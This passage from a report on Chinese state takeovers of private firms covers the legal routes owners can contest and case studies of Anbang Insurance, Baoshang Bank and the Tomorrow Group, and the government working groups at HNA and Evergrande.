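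Without mobilisation, none of these laws gives the state a clear right to run a solvent technology company. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) predicts that the revised mobilisation law will also be useful in confrontations short of war, so mobilisation may not require a shooting conflict. Officials also have less need for a law when a company will follow an informal instruction, as the cooking oil producers did in 2010.

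### The Private Economy Promotion Law

Since 20 May 2025 private companies have had a statute of their own. The Private Economy Promotion Law establishes equal protection and fair competition as principles, according to the legislature's report in Daily News' *China's top legislature supports reform and development through high-quality legislation* (2026). Its more practical provisions regulate what officials may do to a company:

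- They may expropriate or requisition property only under the authority and procedure that a law provides, and must pay fair compensation.
- When they freeze or seize assets in a case, they must separate lawful property from illegal gains, and the company's property from its owner's.
- They may not use administrative or criminal powers to interfere unlawfully in a commercial dispute.

These rules would help an owner most against local officials acting without legal authority. They would be of little use against a takeover under the Insurance Law, because the new statute mainly requires officials to obey existing laws. It also affirms the Party's leadership of the private economy.

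### What an owner can contest in court

An owner can challenge a regulator's decision in court under the Administrative Litigation Law, usually within six months of learning of it. The law covers requisition, expropriation and compensation, as well as interference with a company's right to run its own business. A court can annul a decision if the agency lacked evidence, exceeded its powers, broke procedure or acted in a plainly inappropriate way. The owner can also ask the agency to reconsider before suing.

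Suing does not normally suspend the decision, however, so the takeover group keeps running the company while the case proceeds. Even if the court finds the takeover unlawful, it can leave the decision in place when annulling it would seriously harm the public interest. A regulator could easily make that argument about a large bank or insurer. National defence decisions are harder to challenge, since the courts may not hear suits over "acts of state" in that field. An owner could hardly contest a mobilisation order, although a court might still hear a dispute over compensation for requisitioned servers.

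The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation allows a private company or its legal representative to sue when an agency forces it to merge or sell. At a securities firm under takeover, the regulator's own appointee has the legal representative's powers and is unlikely to sue the regulator. Shareholders who sued would have to persuade the court that the decision had harmed their own rights.

Courts sometimes rule against financial regulators. In 2018 the Beijing High People's Court annulled an insider-trading penalty that CSRC had imposed on an investor, Su Jiahong, after finding that the regulator had not investigated properly. A Western trade diplomat quoted in *China Revises Laws to Bolster Ability to Wage Trade War* said ministries had become more worried about criticism from private firms, and that the government needs a reason to stop a company's shipment. But a fine or a blocked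 shipment is easier to reverse than a change of management, and no owner is known to have overturned a financial firm's takeover in a Chinese court.

Some owners have done better by challenging criminal convictions, at least in clearing their names. The Supreme People's Court acquitted Zhang Wenzhong, founder of the supermarket chain Wumart, in 2018, years after he had left prison. He still controlled the company. In 2019 the same court overturned two of the three convictions of Gu Chujun, who had controlled the refrigerator maker Kelon. The ruling did not return his stake in Kelon, which the state-owned appliance company Hisense had agreed to buy in 2005, around the time of his arrest.

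## Anbang Insurance, 2018 to 2020

China's insurance regulator took over Anbang Insurance Group, a private company and the country's third-largest insurer, on 23 February 2018 and ran it for two years. Although a takeover does not itself transfer ownership, Anbang's private owners lost their shares within six weeks, and a state-run rescue fund came to own 98 percent of the company. Officials had promised that Anbang would stay private, but by July 2026 the fund had not managed to sell the successor company.

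### From car insurance to the Waldorf Astoria

Wu Xiaohui, a businessman from Wenzhou with only a primary school education, founded Anbang in 2004 as a car insurer with 500 million yuan of capital. It stayed small in that business, ranking 16th among property insurers in 2015 with 0.62 percent of the market, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2017). Its growth came from life insurance, where its subsidiary's premiums rose from 1.37 billion yuan in 2013 to 52.9 billion in 2014.

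This jump came from universal life insurance, which combines a death benefit with an investment. Anbang's policies offered high yields and matured quickly, so customers treated them as savings products. Banks sold more than 96 percent of its life policies in 2014, compared with an industry average of 39 percent.

Anbang pledged the proceeds as collateral for large loans and bought assets with the borrowed money. Regulators told Caixin (*In Depth*, 2020) that such loans financed all of its overseas purchases, about 130 billion yuan in total. These included insurers in Europe and Asia, a chain of American luxury hotels, and the Waldorf Astoria in New York, which Anbang bought for $1.95 billion in 2014. In China, Anbang spent 90 billion yuan on 17.8 percent of Minsheng Bank. By the time of the takeover, it had 1.97 trillion yuan in assets, according to Caixin's *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance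 Regulator*.

Anbang risked having to repay customers before it could sell the assets their premiums had bought. If a customer pays 100,000 yuan for a two-year policy and the insurer puts the money into a hotel, the insurer must repay it with interest after two years, but a hotel takes time to sell. The insurer can use new customers' premiums instead, as long as it keeps selling policies. By the end of 2017, Anbang had sold 1.5 trillion yuan of policies, mostly short- and medium-term, that would fall due between 2018 and 2020.

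### Where the capital came from

An insurer's owners have to put in their own money to absorb losses, and the amount limits how much business the insurer can safely write. On paper, Anbang's registered capital rose from 12 billion yuan in 2011 to 61.9 billion in September 2014, the most of any Chinese insurer. Nearly 50 billion came from 31 companies that became shareholders in 2014, according to Caixin (2019). They joined eight existing shareholders, including the state-owned carmaker SAIC and the state oil company Sinopec.

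Most of the newcomers were small and obscure, among them car dealers and mine operators. Caixin found in their registration documents that nine of them had registered in Chengdu on the same day in December 2012 and had held their first shareholder meetings at the same venue. They paid for their Anbang shares through accounts at Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank, which Anbang controlled. Eighty-six individuals were behind the layers of companies, and their combined holdings were worth 560 million yuan, less than 1 percent of Anbang's reported capital. Ten of them had Wu's surname, and another ten had his mother's.

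The Taipei Times (2016) reported that Wu did not appear as an owner in Anbang's filings, and explained that wealthy Chinese often hold shares through trusted relatives or acquaintances known as "white gloves". Anbang replied that its shareholders had made every disclosure the law required.

The money allegedly went round in a circle:

1. Anbang's property insurance subsidiary sold investment policies to the public.
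2. It transferred part of the proceeds to companies that Wu controlled.
3. Those companies bought new shares in the parent, often through further layers of companies.
4. The parent recorded the payments as fresh capital.

Anbang's property insurer put 27 billion yuan into six companies between March and May 2014 and withdrew it by late November. Meanwhile, shareholders of all six had invested in companies that directly or indirectly owned Anbang. If policyholders' money paid for those investments, Anbang had no real capital to absorb losses, because it owed that money back to the policyholders.

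Anbang disputed this reporting in what Fortune (2017) called an unusually public war of words with Caixin. The dispute gave Caixin a stake in the story, but Caixin relied mainly on public company records, and Shanghai prosecutors later made much the same accusation. They said that Anbang's property insurer had collected more than 723 billion yuan through illicit sales, and that nearly 50 billion yuan of that had gone into the parent company in 2014.

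Regulators had tried to check the new shareholders by visiting them, and saw busy offices in expensive buildings. After the takeover, officials discovered that Wu had spent 40 million yuan of the company's money renting the offices and hiring people to sit in them.

### Wu Xiaohui's detention and trial

For years Wu had powerful connections. He had married a granddaughter of former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping and had business ties with Chen Xiaolu, a famous general's son, although Chen insisted he was only a consultant. Industry insiders told Caixin for *The Warning Shot* (2018) that Wu could walk freely into the offices of senior officials at the insurance regulator, CIRC, and persuade them to revise rules. Xiang Junbo, who headed CIRC from 2011, had encouraged aggressive insurers.

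Some of this protection was gone before 2017. The Deng family had met in late 2014 and concluded that none of its members had links to Anbang, and in 2016 the National Audit Office found fraudulent transactions between parts of the group. Police began to investigate in March 2017. According to the prosecutors, Wu told senior staff to leave China or take time off, replace their computers and phones, and delete their emails. He also ordered security guards to keep regulators out of the building, while he appeared at public conferences to quell rumours that he was in trouble.

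In April 2017 the authorities announced a corruption investigation into Xiang. CIRC opened its own inquiry into Anbang in May, and police detained Wu in June. Anbang said only that he could not perform his duties for "personal reasons". According to China Banking News, CIRC inspectors worked inside the company from June and reported breaches of laws and regulations. In 2017 the regulator also barred Anbang's life subsidiary from offering new products for three months and ordered it to stop selling universal life policies.

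Wu stood trial in Shanghai on 28 March 2018, nine months after his detention. He first disputed the charges, pleading ignorance of the law, and then admitted his guilt, according to the court. On 10 May the court sentenced him to 18 years in prison and confiscated 10.5 billion yuan of his assets, according to Caixin's *An Era Ends at Anbang as Founder Sentenced to Prison* (2018). The court found that he had falsified the financial reports of Anbang's property insurer to get its products approved, defrauded investors of 65.2 billion yuan, which was the part of the illicit sales that the insurer had not recovered, and embezzled another 10 billion.

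Wang (2018) reports in *Quick Take* that Wu then rejected the convictions and appealed. A higher court upheld them later that year. Because Wu contested the convictions, his admission at trial is weak evidence on its own. The financial records are stronger evidence that the fraud happened, although no one outside the Chinese authorities has been able to examine all of them.

### What the takeover group did

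CIRC took over Anbang on the ground that illegal business practices might seriously threaten the company's solvency, according to China Daily's *Chinese insurance regulator takes over Anbang Insurance* (2018). CIRC therefore did not have to show that Anbang's solvency was already inadequate.

CIRC set up a 31-person takeover group in coordination with the central bank, the banking and securities regulators and the foreign exchange administration. He Xiaofeng, a senior CIRC official, led the group, which assumed the functions of the shareholders, the board of directors and the supervisory board. The owners kept their shares but could no longer vote. This mattered in April, because a Chinese company normally needs its shareholders' consent to change its capital, and the group could now give that consent.

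Officials then needed almost a year to establish what Anbang owned. Caixin counted more than 300 affiliated companies, 8,000 bank accounts, and loans or credit lines from 20 banks in the material the officials examined. Wu had used a string of connected transactions to carry an asset worth 400 million yuan at 40 billion, for a paper profit of 39.6 billion. Wu and his associates had also registered many of the group's assets in their own names, so the officials had to go to court to recover them.

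The work outlasted the original one-year term, and the regulator extended the takeover for a second year.

### How the old owners lost their shares

On 4 April 2018 the China Insurance Security Fund put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang. *China injects $9.7b into Anbang* (Zander, 2018) reports that the fund collects money from the insurance industry to rescue failing insurers and had a balance of 116 billion yuan that January. The injection equalled more than half of that balance. The Ministry of Finance controls the fund, according to Zhang, Leng and Chow (2021), although China Daily described it as non-governmental.

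When a company issues new shares, existing owners normally keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. Anbang had registered capital of 61.9 billion yuan. If the fund had bought 60.8 billion new shares at one yuan each, registered capital would have risen to 122.7 billion yuan, and the old private owners would still have held about half.

But Anbang's registered capital stayed at 61.9 billion yuan, as Pan (2018) noted in *Bailout Fund Injects $9.66 Billion Into Anbang*. The fund's money replaced the old capital:

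| Shareholder | Before | With ordinary dilution | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 private companies | about 98% | 49.6% | 0% |
| SAIC | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.22% |
| Sinopec | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.55% |
| Insurance security fund | 0% | 49.6% | 98.23% |
| Total capital (yuan) | 61.9 billion | 122.7 billion | 61.9 billion |

The regulator achieved this by revoking its earlier approval of capital that some shareholders had put in, saying that the injections had involved illegal fundraising and forged documents, according to Li (2018) in *CISF gives Anbang capital injection*. An insurer needs the regulator's approval to raise its capital, so without it the shares had no legal basis. On this reasoning, the owners had paid with other people's money, so there was nothing to buy back from them.

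This reasoning is persuasive for the capital added in 2014, which prosecutors traced to policyholders. But the 31 companies that joined that year had put in only about 50 billion yuan. The other 11 billion or so that the fund replaced must have belonged to private shareholders who had invested earlier. Perhaps the regulator found similar faults in earlier capital increases, but the published case against Wu focused on 2014.

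The regulator revoked the approvals five weeks before the court convicted Wu, so the owners lost their shares through an administrative decision. SAIC and Sinopec, both state-owned, kept the same percentages as before.

To do this, the regulator needed its power over licences as well as its takeover power. An unlisted technology company, by contrast, does not normally need a regulator's permission to issue shares. A revision of the Insurance Law under discussion in November 2026 would do more to expose hidden controlling shareholders and rewrite the rules on bailouts and early intervention, according to Caixin's *Troubled Anbang*.

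### The policies and the assets

In March 2019 officials approved a plan to split Anbang in two. A new company, Dajia Insurance Group, would take the life insurance, pension, car insurance and asset management businesses, and four overseas investments including the Waldorf Astoria. The old Anbang would keep the assets involved in Wu's case and pay off its remaining policies without selling new ones.

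Dajia's capital seems to have come from the original rescue. In April 2019 Anbang cut its registered capital to 41.54 billion yuan, as Wu and Lin (2019) reported in *Anbang Cuts Registered Capital, Allowing Creditors to Demand Repayment*. The reduction of 20.36 billion equals Dajia's registered capital, as given in Dajia Insurance's *Announcement on Reorganization of Anbang Insurance Group* (2019). The same three shareholders held both companies in the same proportions. The cut gave Anbang's creditors 45 days to demand repayment or more security.

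Policyholders fared much better in the takeover than shareholders. Of some 1.5 trillion yuan of risky policies, only about 800 billion yuan was paid out in cash, while Dajia took on the other 700 billion or so as longer-term policies, according to Caixin's *Anbang to Disband and Liquidate as Restructuring Ends* (2020). The new policies had maturities of five years or more, and spreading out the payments spared the government a much larger bailout. The regulator therefore overstated the payout when it announced in February 2020 that the full 1.5 trillion yuan had been paid on time, as reported in Caixin's *Regulator Ends Two-Year Takeover of Fallen Anbang Insurance* (2020).

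The group raised cash for the rest by borrowing an estimated 83 billion yuan from banks and selling an estimated 75 billion yuan of assets. In the second half of 2019 it sold shares in a state construction company and the property developer Vanke for 11 billion yuan, and a stake in China Merchants Bank for 14.7 billion yuan.

Other assets were harder to sell. The officials offered 35 percent of Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank in December 2018 and found no buyer. A year later they offered the 55.5 percent that Anbang and its affiliates held, for 26.2 billion yuan, but ownership disputes delayed the sale. The bank had lent Anbang 9 billion yuan to buy assets overseas, and Wu and his associates had registered those assets as their own.

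By March 2020, eight of Anbang's 15 overseas purchases had been sold and three more were being sold, for a combined 80 billion yuan. Dajia had also agreed to sell the American luxury hotels for an estimated $5.8 billion, slightly more than Anbang had paid. But the buyer, the South Korean firm Mirae Asset, withdrew during the pandemic, and a Delaware court ruled that it was entitled to do so.

Dajia finished selling Anbang's foreign financial companies in July 2025, according to Caproasia. In early 2026 it was considering selling the Waldorf Astoria after a renovation that cost about $2 billion. In November 2026 it was trying to sell the InterContinental hotel in Chicago for just over $150 million. The price per room was almost 70 percent below its peak, according to JRJ's *一险企“开门红”产品个险承保规模破55亿元* (2026).

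The power to sell such assets also created opportunities for corruption. A court sentenced Fu Fei, the takeover group's deputy head, to 13 years in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Prosecutors alleged that a property developer's chairman helped him buy a home for over 3 million yuan less than the market price, and that he helped the developer acquire an Anbang project in Hangzhou cheaply. His appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the business news outlet Yicai. Caixin reported that month that He Xiaofeng, who had led the group and then became Dajia's chairman, had been taken away on 9 October 2025. At the time of the report, the authorities had not publicly announced an investigation of him.

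### The promise of private ownership

CIRC said on the day of the takeover that Anbang's private nature would not change. When the rescue fund invested six weeks later, the regulator described the fund's stake as temporary and said private capital would replace it. Anbang said it would look for private investors in elderly care, health care and internet technology.

The takeover ended on 22 February 2020, and the regulator again said it planned to privatize Dajia. Sources close to the takeover group told Caixin that a private Chinese company, a state-owned company and a foreign company would each take about 20 percent. The fund would keep about 33 percent for a transition period. Even under this plan, the fund and the state-owned investor would together have held a majority at first.

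None of these investors bought a stake. In July 2021 the fund and Sinopec offered 98.78 percent of Dajia at auction for 33.57 billion yuan. They extended the deadline twice and then relisted the shares at a 10 percent discount, but found no buyer, the newspaper Times Weekly reported in July 2026. In 2024 Dajia tried to sell its pension subsidiary separately, according to Caixin's *Anbang’s Rescuer Seeks to Sell Off Annuity Unit* (2024). The subsidiary was still part of the group two years later.

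The fund still held 98.23 percent in July 2026, the same share as in 2018. The state had by then owned the insurer for more than eight years, although the law limited the takeover to two. Caixin's *Dajia Insurance Unit Seeks Buyers for Shenzhen Commercial Properties* (2026) called Dajia state-owned. The fund's chairman became Dajia's Party secretary in October 2025, and the general manager, a former banking regulator, became its legal representative in June 2026.

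Officials probably meant the promise, since it would make little sense to auction a company twice, the second time at a discount, while secretly planning to keep it. The fund also had good reason to want its money back. It had put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang, and Caixin reported in 2026 that it had still not recovered that money. Its 2021 asking price of 33.38 billion yuan was far below that amount, though well above the roughly 20 billion of capital it had in Dajia. Dajia also seems to have some value as a business, since it collected almost 150 billion yuan in premiums in 2025 and earned more than 8 percent on its investments.

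But the regulator promised only that Anbang would have private shareholders, not that they would be the existing owners, and it reserved the right to choose them.

### Insolvency or politics

Observers disagreed from the start about why the state took over Anbang. *China's financial regulator takes over the country's third largest insurance company* (BOFIT, 2018), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, described the takeover as an attempt to prevent insolvency and protect customers. *China takes over insurance firm as ex-boss in 'economic crimes' net* (Millennium Post, 2018), an agency report, emphasised the government's campaign to rein in politically connected companies. *China Takes Control of Anbang Insurance to Curtail M&A Deals* (Tang, 2018) presented the seizure as a warning to conglomerates buying companies abroad.

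Anbang was in real financial danger, but the evidence that it was insolvent is weaker than it appears. People with knowledge of the matter told Caixin that its liabilities exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan at the end of June 2018, four months after the takeover. That gap was only 2.6 percent of the assets' value at the time, 3.2 trillion yuan, so slightly higher prices for the hotels and bank shares would have closed it.

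The shortage of cash is better established. Anbang owed its customers 1.5 trillion yuan within three years and had tied up much of the money in assets it could not sell quickly. The regulator made this worse in 2017 by stopping the sales that brought in new premiums. Still, a company that can pay existing customers only with new customers' premiums is in trouble even if no regulator intervenes.

The political reading explains the timing better. Anbang's shareholding had looked suspicious since 2014, and Caixin investigated it in 2015, but the authorities did not act against Wu until 2017. That year they also removed the head of the regulator that had indulged him and ran wider campaigns against corruption, financial risk and large foreign acquisitions.

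However, politics does not explain the takeover itself well. By February 2018 Wu had been in detention for eight months and no longer ran Anbang. Removing him did not require the state to spend 60.8 billion yuan on a rescue and assume responsibility for the company's policies. Wu probably fell when he did because he had lost his political protection. The state had to take over Anbang because its policies were maturing, and they would have started to fall due in 2018 even if he had kept his friends in Beijing.

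## Baoshang Bank and the Tomorrow Group

Fifteen months after regulators took over Anbang, they took over Baoshang Bank, a mid-sized private lender in Inner Mongolia. It belonged to the Tomorrow Group, a conglomerate that the financier Xiao Jianhua had founded in 1999. The state had kept Anbang's business going under a new name and protected its customers, but it left Baoshang's largest creditors with part of the loss and eventually let the bank go bankrupt. In July 2020, three weeks before the central bank announced the bankruptcy, regulators took over nine more of Xiao's financial firms at once.

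### A bank that lent to its owner

Xiao's group held its financial firms through nominees, companies that owned shares in their own names on the group's behalf. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover, later described Baoshang's ownership in an article translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*. Of the bank's 79 corporate shareholders, 35 belonged to Tomorrow, and together they held 89.27 percent of the shares. Their average stake was about 2.6 percent, below the 5 percent at which an investor needs the regulator's approval to buy into a Chinese bank. The group used similar methods elsewhere. In 2017 the magazine New Fortune linked it to more than 40 financial institutions, according to Zhang and colleagues.

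Between 2005 and 2019, Baoshang made 347 loans worth 156 billion yuan to 209 shell companies that Tomorrow controlled, and every loan went bad. A source at Baoshang told Caixin for *How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing* (2020) that the bank never pursued the borrowers. The group also raised money on the bank's shares through New Times Trust, another Tomorrow company, which sold investors hundreds of products backed by Baoshang stakes, often at inflated valuations. These investors stood to lose their collateral if the bank failed.

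Baoshang's published accounts showed a healthy bank, with only 1.6 percent of its loans reported as bad in mid-2015. But a task force investigating Tomorrow in May 2017 found that the group had by then taken 150 billion yuan from the bank.

Bribes gave local regulators a reason not to scrutinise Baoshang. Caixin (2021) reported that the Party's discipline commission had uncovered 700 million yuan in bribes to them, about 80 percent of it connected to the bank. Baoshang also shows that a Party organisation inside a company does not guarantee that the Party controls it. The bank's chairman, Li Zhenxi, was also its Party secretary until 2014, but Zhou describes him as an agent of the main shareholder and the bank's Party committee as virtually non-existent.

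### Xiao's removal from Hong Kong

In January 2017, a group of people took Xiao from the Four Seasons Hotel in Hong Kong, where he was living. He left in a wheelchair in the early hours with his head covered, according to Rappler (2022). Mainland police had no legal authority to make arrests in Hong Kong at the time, and DW's *Chinese-Canadian tycoon Xiao jailed for 13 years* (2022) refers to reports that he was abducted. His next known appearance was in a Shanghai court five and a half years later.

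Holding Xiao did not give the state control of his companies. The nominee companies and his managers were still in place, so the network could operate without him. For more than two years, the authorities ordered Tomorrow to sell risky assets and recover the missing money. The group sold stakes in several brokers and regional banks, some of them to state-owned enterprises. But new debts kept emerging, and regulators suspected it of moving assets between subsidiaries for temporary relief. Baoshang kept raising money to prevent a run.

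### The takeover of May 2019

On 24 May 2019, the central bank and the banking regulator, CBIRC, took over Baoshang for one year. They cited serious credit risk and acted under the banking statutes, according to NAFMII (2019), the interbank market's industry association. A takeover group gained the power to run the bank and appointed the state-owned China Construction Bank as custodian to handle its daily business. Officials had not directly taken over a private bank in 20 years.

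Baoshang had 4.73 million customers and nearly 300 billion yuan of dealings with more than 700 other institutions, so a sudden failure could have spread widely. The authorities guaranteed all individual deposits. They also fully guaranteed claims of up to 50 million yuan held by companies and other banks, which covered 99.98 percent of corporate creditors, according to Caixin's *Regulators Move to Restructure Troubled Baoshang Bank* (2019). Creditors with larger claims would get back 90 percent on average. An official on the takeover team said that paying everyone in full would have encouraged institutions to buy high-interest products without checking the risks.

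### What one large creditor recovered

The authorities did not announce how the guarantee varied among the larger claims. Several sources described it to Caixin for *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019). For money lent by other financial institutions, the scale was:

| Size of claim (yuan) | Share of principal guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 million | 100% |
| 50 million to 100 million | 100% |
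| 100 million to 2 billion | at least 90% |
| 2 billion to 5 billion | 80% |
| Over 5 billion | 70% |

Suppose that another bank had lent Baoshang 3 billion yuan:

- The guarantee covered 80 percent of the principal, so the lender received 2.4 billion yuan.
- It could still pursue the other 600 million yuan through the courts, though with little prospect of payment once Baoshang's good assets had gone to other banks.
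- The central bank estimated that without public money creditors would have recovered less than 60 percent on average. The lender would then have received under 1.8 billion yuan.

This calculation applies one rate to the whole claim, as the sources' description implies. A lender owed 2.1 billion yuan would then have received 1.68 billion, less than the 1.71 billion for a lender owed 1.9 billion. If each rate applied only to the part of the claim within its band, as with income tax, the lender in the earlier example would have received 2.61 billion.

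The central bank's estimate of under 60 percent is consistent with the bank's accounts. Baoshang owed 521.8 billion yuan, and inspectors found a shortfall of 220 billion. That left assets worth about 302 billion, or 58 percent of the debts. Zhou wrote that without a rescue, ordinary creditors would have received only 500,000 yuan each. That figure is the deposit insurance limit, and a liquidation would have paid large creditors more.

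Caixin put the large creditors' combined losses at about 30 billion yuan, around one-seventh of the shortfall. The authorities used about 170 billion yuan of public funds, though more than 100 billion of this was central bank lending and liquidity support, which is not necessarily a loss. Even so, the state protected creditors from most of the losses.

### The shock to other small banks

The partial losses frightened lenders because they had expected the state to cover everyone's losses, as it had for two decades. Small banks depended on negotiable certificates of deposit, which are short-term debt sold mainly to other financial institutions. A bank that cannot sell new certificates may be unable to repay the old ones.

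Magnani and Wang (2023), in *Wholesale Funding Runs, Spreads and Central Bank Interventions*, studied this market in the five weeks before the takeover and the eight weeks after. They defined a run as a week in which at least 90 percent of a bank's certificate offerings failed. The share of banks suffering a run rose from under 2 percent to as much as 25 percent. Banks in a run could replace only 10 percent of their outstanding certificates, and offering a higher yield did not help. Lenders avoided weaker banks in particular, but many of the banks avoided appear to have been solvent, based on the researchers' model.

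The central bank injected 400 billion yuan in the first three days, according to GlobalCapital's *China banking*. Magnani and Wang found that these injections were no larger than usual for a tax or holiday season, and that targeted help came only on 14 June, three weeks after the takeover. The central bank then expanded two lending facilities by a combined 300 billion yuan and accepted certificates as collateral in one of them. The share of banks facing a run fell to about 6 percent.

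Bank of Jinzhou, a lender in the north-east, was among the worst affected. It sold 18 certificates for 5.8 billion yuan in the 15 days before the takeover, but only two, for 0.2 billion, in the 15 days after. Liu, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Let a Small Bank Fail*, report that the authorities guaranteed its new certificates on 10 June. They name five other small banks that ran into severe trouble, including Chengdu Rural Commercial Bank, which Anbang controlled. The central or local government helped all six, and no creditor lost money.

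Magnani and Wang emphasise the weakness of the banks that lenders avoided in the panic, while Liu and colleagues attribute the panic to a loss of faith in future bailouts. Liu and colleagues have good evidence, since borrowing costs rose even for small banks unlike Baoshang, and rose more in provinces whose governments had less money for a rescue. But both explanations can be true, because a bank's weakness matters much more to a lender who no longer expects the state to rescue it.

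The central bank justified treating Baoshang more harshly by saying it was insolvent. The People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2020* (2020) says that a bank that is merely short of cash can be repaired while it stays open, whereas an insolvent one should normally leave the market. The distinction was less clear in practice. Bank of Jinzhou had to sell 150 billion yuan of bad assets and raise 12.1 billion in new capital, so its problems went beyond a shortage of cash. The report also says the decision should take into account a bank's connections to other institutions and the state of the market. After what happened in June, officials had good reason to avoid further losses for creditors.

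### The bankruptcy

The takeover group first looked for investors to recapitalise Baoshang, but found none because the losses were too large. It then moved the good business to two other banks. Mengshang Bank, a new lender that opened on 30 April 2020, took over the operations in Inner Mongolia, and Huishang Bank acquired the four branches elsewhere. The national deposit insurance fund paid 6.6 billion yuan for 27.5 percent of Mengshang. The other shareholders were Huishang, local governments, several state-owned companies and a unit of China Construction Bank. The fund also gave Huishang 34.4 billion yuan to help cover losses on the assets it acquired.

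The old bank kept its shareholders and unguaranteed debts. The central bank announced on 6 August 2020 that Baoshang would file for bankruptcy. A Beijing court accepted the case that November and declared the bank bankrupt in February 2021. Baoshang was the first Chinese commercial bank to go through liquidation in court, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020). Hainan Development Bank had closed in 1998, but by administrative order. Holders of Baoshang's subordinated bonds, which rank below ordinary debts, lost their money. BBVA Research's *China Banking Monitor* (2020) found that these losses had only a limited effect on the market, unlike the takeover 18 months earlier.

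The shareholders' equity, recorded in the books at 31.8 billion yuan, was worthless. Outside investors fared worse than in the Anbang takeover, in which the state companies SAIC and Sinopec kept their percentage stakes. Investors whom Zhou did not identify as part of Tomorrow held nearly 11 percent of Baoshang's shares, and they lost everything too. But the law was simpler. Because the shareholders of an insolvent company have nothing left to claim, the regulator did not need to cancel past approvals of Baoshang's capital.

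Mengshang has since stayed in business. Ding and Zhang (2025), in *The Next Step for Deposit Insurance*, report four consecutive years of profit and a bad-loan ratio of 1.02 percent at the end of 2024. But that year's profit was only 180 million yuan, and it excludes expected losses from absorbing 12 village banks.

### Nine firms in one day

On 17 July 2020, three weeks before the bankruptcy announcement, regulators took over nine more Tomorrow firms. CBIRC took over four insurers and two trust companies, and the securities regulator, CSRC, took over two brokers and a futures firm. The CSRC said it acted because its three firms had concealed who controlled them or how much they owned, according to China Banking News' *China’s Financial Authorities Take over Nine Insurers, Trust Companies and Brokers*. Reuters' *China seizes financial firms linked to conglomerate* (2020) reported that the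 nine had more than 1.2 trillion yuan in assets. The largest, Huaxia Life, was bigger than Baoshang.

Regulators took over all nine firms at once because their businesses were closely connected. If officials had taken over only one insurer, the group could have used the other firms to raise money or move assets. Regulators wanted to remove every financial licence Tomorrow still had, whereas at Anbang the state had taken over a single group through its parent company.

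The next day, Tomorrow Group (2020) publicly accused regulators of exaggerating the risks and obstructing its managers. It said it had about 2 billion yuan available to repay investors in New Times Trust's products, but that officials had repeatedly rejected its applications to repay them. Regulators may well have made an orderly sale harder. But Caixin reported that Tomorrow's misappropriation from financial institutions could exceed 500 billion yuan, so 2 billion would have made little difference to the group as a whole.

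In July 2021 the regulators extended all nine takeovers to 16 July 2022, for a total of two years, Lincoln Daily News reported. The Shanghai First Intermediate Court tried Xiao and Tomorrow Holdings on 4 July 2022, shortly before the takeovers expired, and sentenced Xiao on 19 August to 13 years in prison. It fined him 6.5 million yuan and his company 55.03 billion yuan, a record in China, and ordered them to return their illegal gains, according to *Tomorrow Holdings Fined $8.14 billion* (Zou, 2022).

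The offences were illegally taking deposits from the public, misusing entrusted property, illegally using funds, and bribery. Kholodnova reported in *In China, a billionaire was sentenced to 13 years in prison* that, according to the court, Xiao and the company had given officials more than 680 million yuan in shares, property, cash and other assets between 2001 and 2021, a period that ends four years after he disappeared. The court reduced the punishment because both defendants had confessed and helped to recover money. Outsiders could not easily check Xiao's confession, since China treated him as a Chinese citizen and barred Canadian diplomats from the trial.

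By then regulators had begun to find new owners for the nine firms:

| Firm | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Huaxia Life | Ruizhong Life, which belongs to the insurance security fund and a state-backed investment fund, took over the business in 2023 |
| Tianan Life | Zhonghui Life, which belongs to the state investor Central Huijin and the insurance security fund, took over the business in 2023 |
| Tianan Property Insurance | A new insurer led by Shanghai's state energy company, Shenergy, took over the business in 2024 |
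| Yi'an Property Insurance | The private carmaker BYD acquired it through a bankruptcy reorganisation in 2023 |
| New Times Securities | The central state-owned group China Chengtong bought it in 2022 and renamed it Chengtong Securities |
| Guosheng Securities and Guosheng Futures | A state-owned group from Jiangxi province gained control of their parent in 2022 |
| New China Trust | A court declared it bankrupt in 2023 |
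| New Times Trust | Later ownership unclear |

Most of Tomorrow's business therefore passed to various parts of the state, including central government companies, a city and a province. The exception was Yi'an, an online insurer small enough for a private buyer to afford. BYD bought the company to get a licence to sell insurance for its cars. Huaxia and the two Tianan companies needed far more capital, which state investors supplied, as they had at Anbang and Baoshang.

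## Government working groups at HNA and Evergrande

HNA Group ran airlines and Evergrande built apartments, so no takeover statute applied to either when it ran out of money. The provincial governments of Hainan and Guangdong sent in working groups instead. HNA owed about 1.1 trillion yuan and Evergrande roughly 1.9 trillion yuan (about $300 billion at the time). HNA's airline went to a private steelmaker in 2021 and kept flying. Evergrande is in liquidation, and by October 2026 its Hong Kong liquidators had recovered about 1 percent of what creditors claimed.

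### Where a working group gets its power

*破局重生*, the law firm Han Kun's (2025) guide for investors in failing companies, explains that local governments decide case by case whether to form a working group. Its members may come from the police, the tax and housing authorities and the financial regulators. They may also come from the propaganda department, the internet regulator and the office that receives public complaints, presumably because a large failure brings protests and bad press. The group coordinates these departments with each other and with the courts, and it can help find money.

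A manager who ignored a government working group would be ignoring the people who tax and license the company and can investigate it. The government could also send a working group to a heavily indebted AI developer, but a developer with plenty of cash would have less reason to accept one.

Officially, HNA and Evergrande both asked for help. But Caixin's *Government Team to Deal With HNA's Worsening Liquidity Crisis* (2020) reported that Hainan's government decided to send a team eight days before HNA announced it. Guangdong's government summoned Evergrande's founder and announced its working group on the same day. Both companies had good reason to want help because they were close to default, but they could hardly have refused it.

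### Hainan's officials at HNA

HNA began in 1989 as a regional airline with 10 million yuan from the Hainan government, according to Caixin's *From Skies to Shackles, HNA Founder Chen Feng Sentenced to 12 Years* (2025). Its co-founders, Chen Feng and Wang Jian, later spent more than $50 billion, mostly borrowed, on foreign assets including stakes in Deutsche Bank and Hilton. The 2017 campaign against such purchases, which also hit Anbang, cut off HNA's foreign funding. Wang died in an accident in France in 2018. HNA had been selling assets for more than two years when the pandemic reduced demand for flights.

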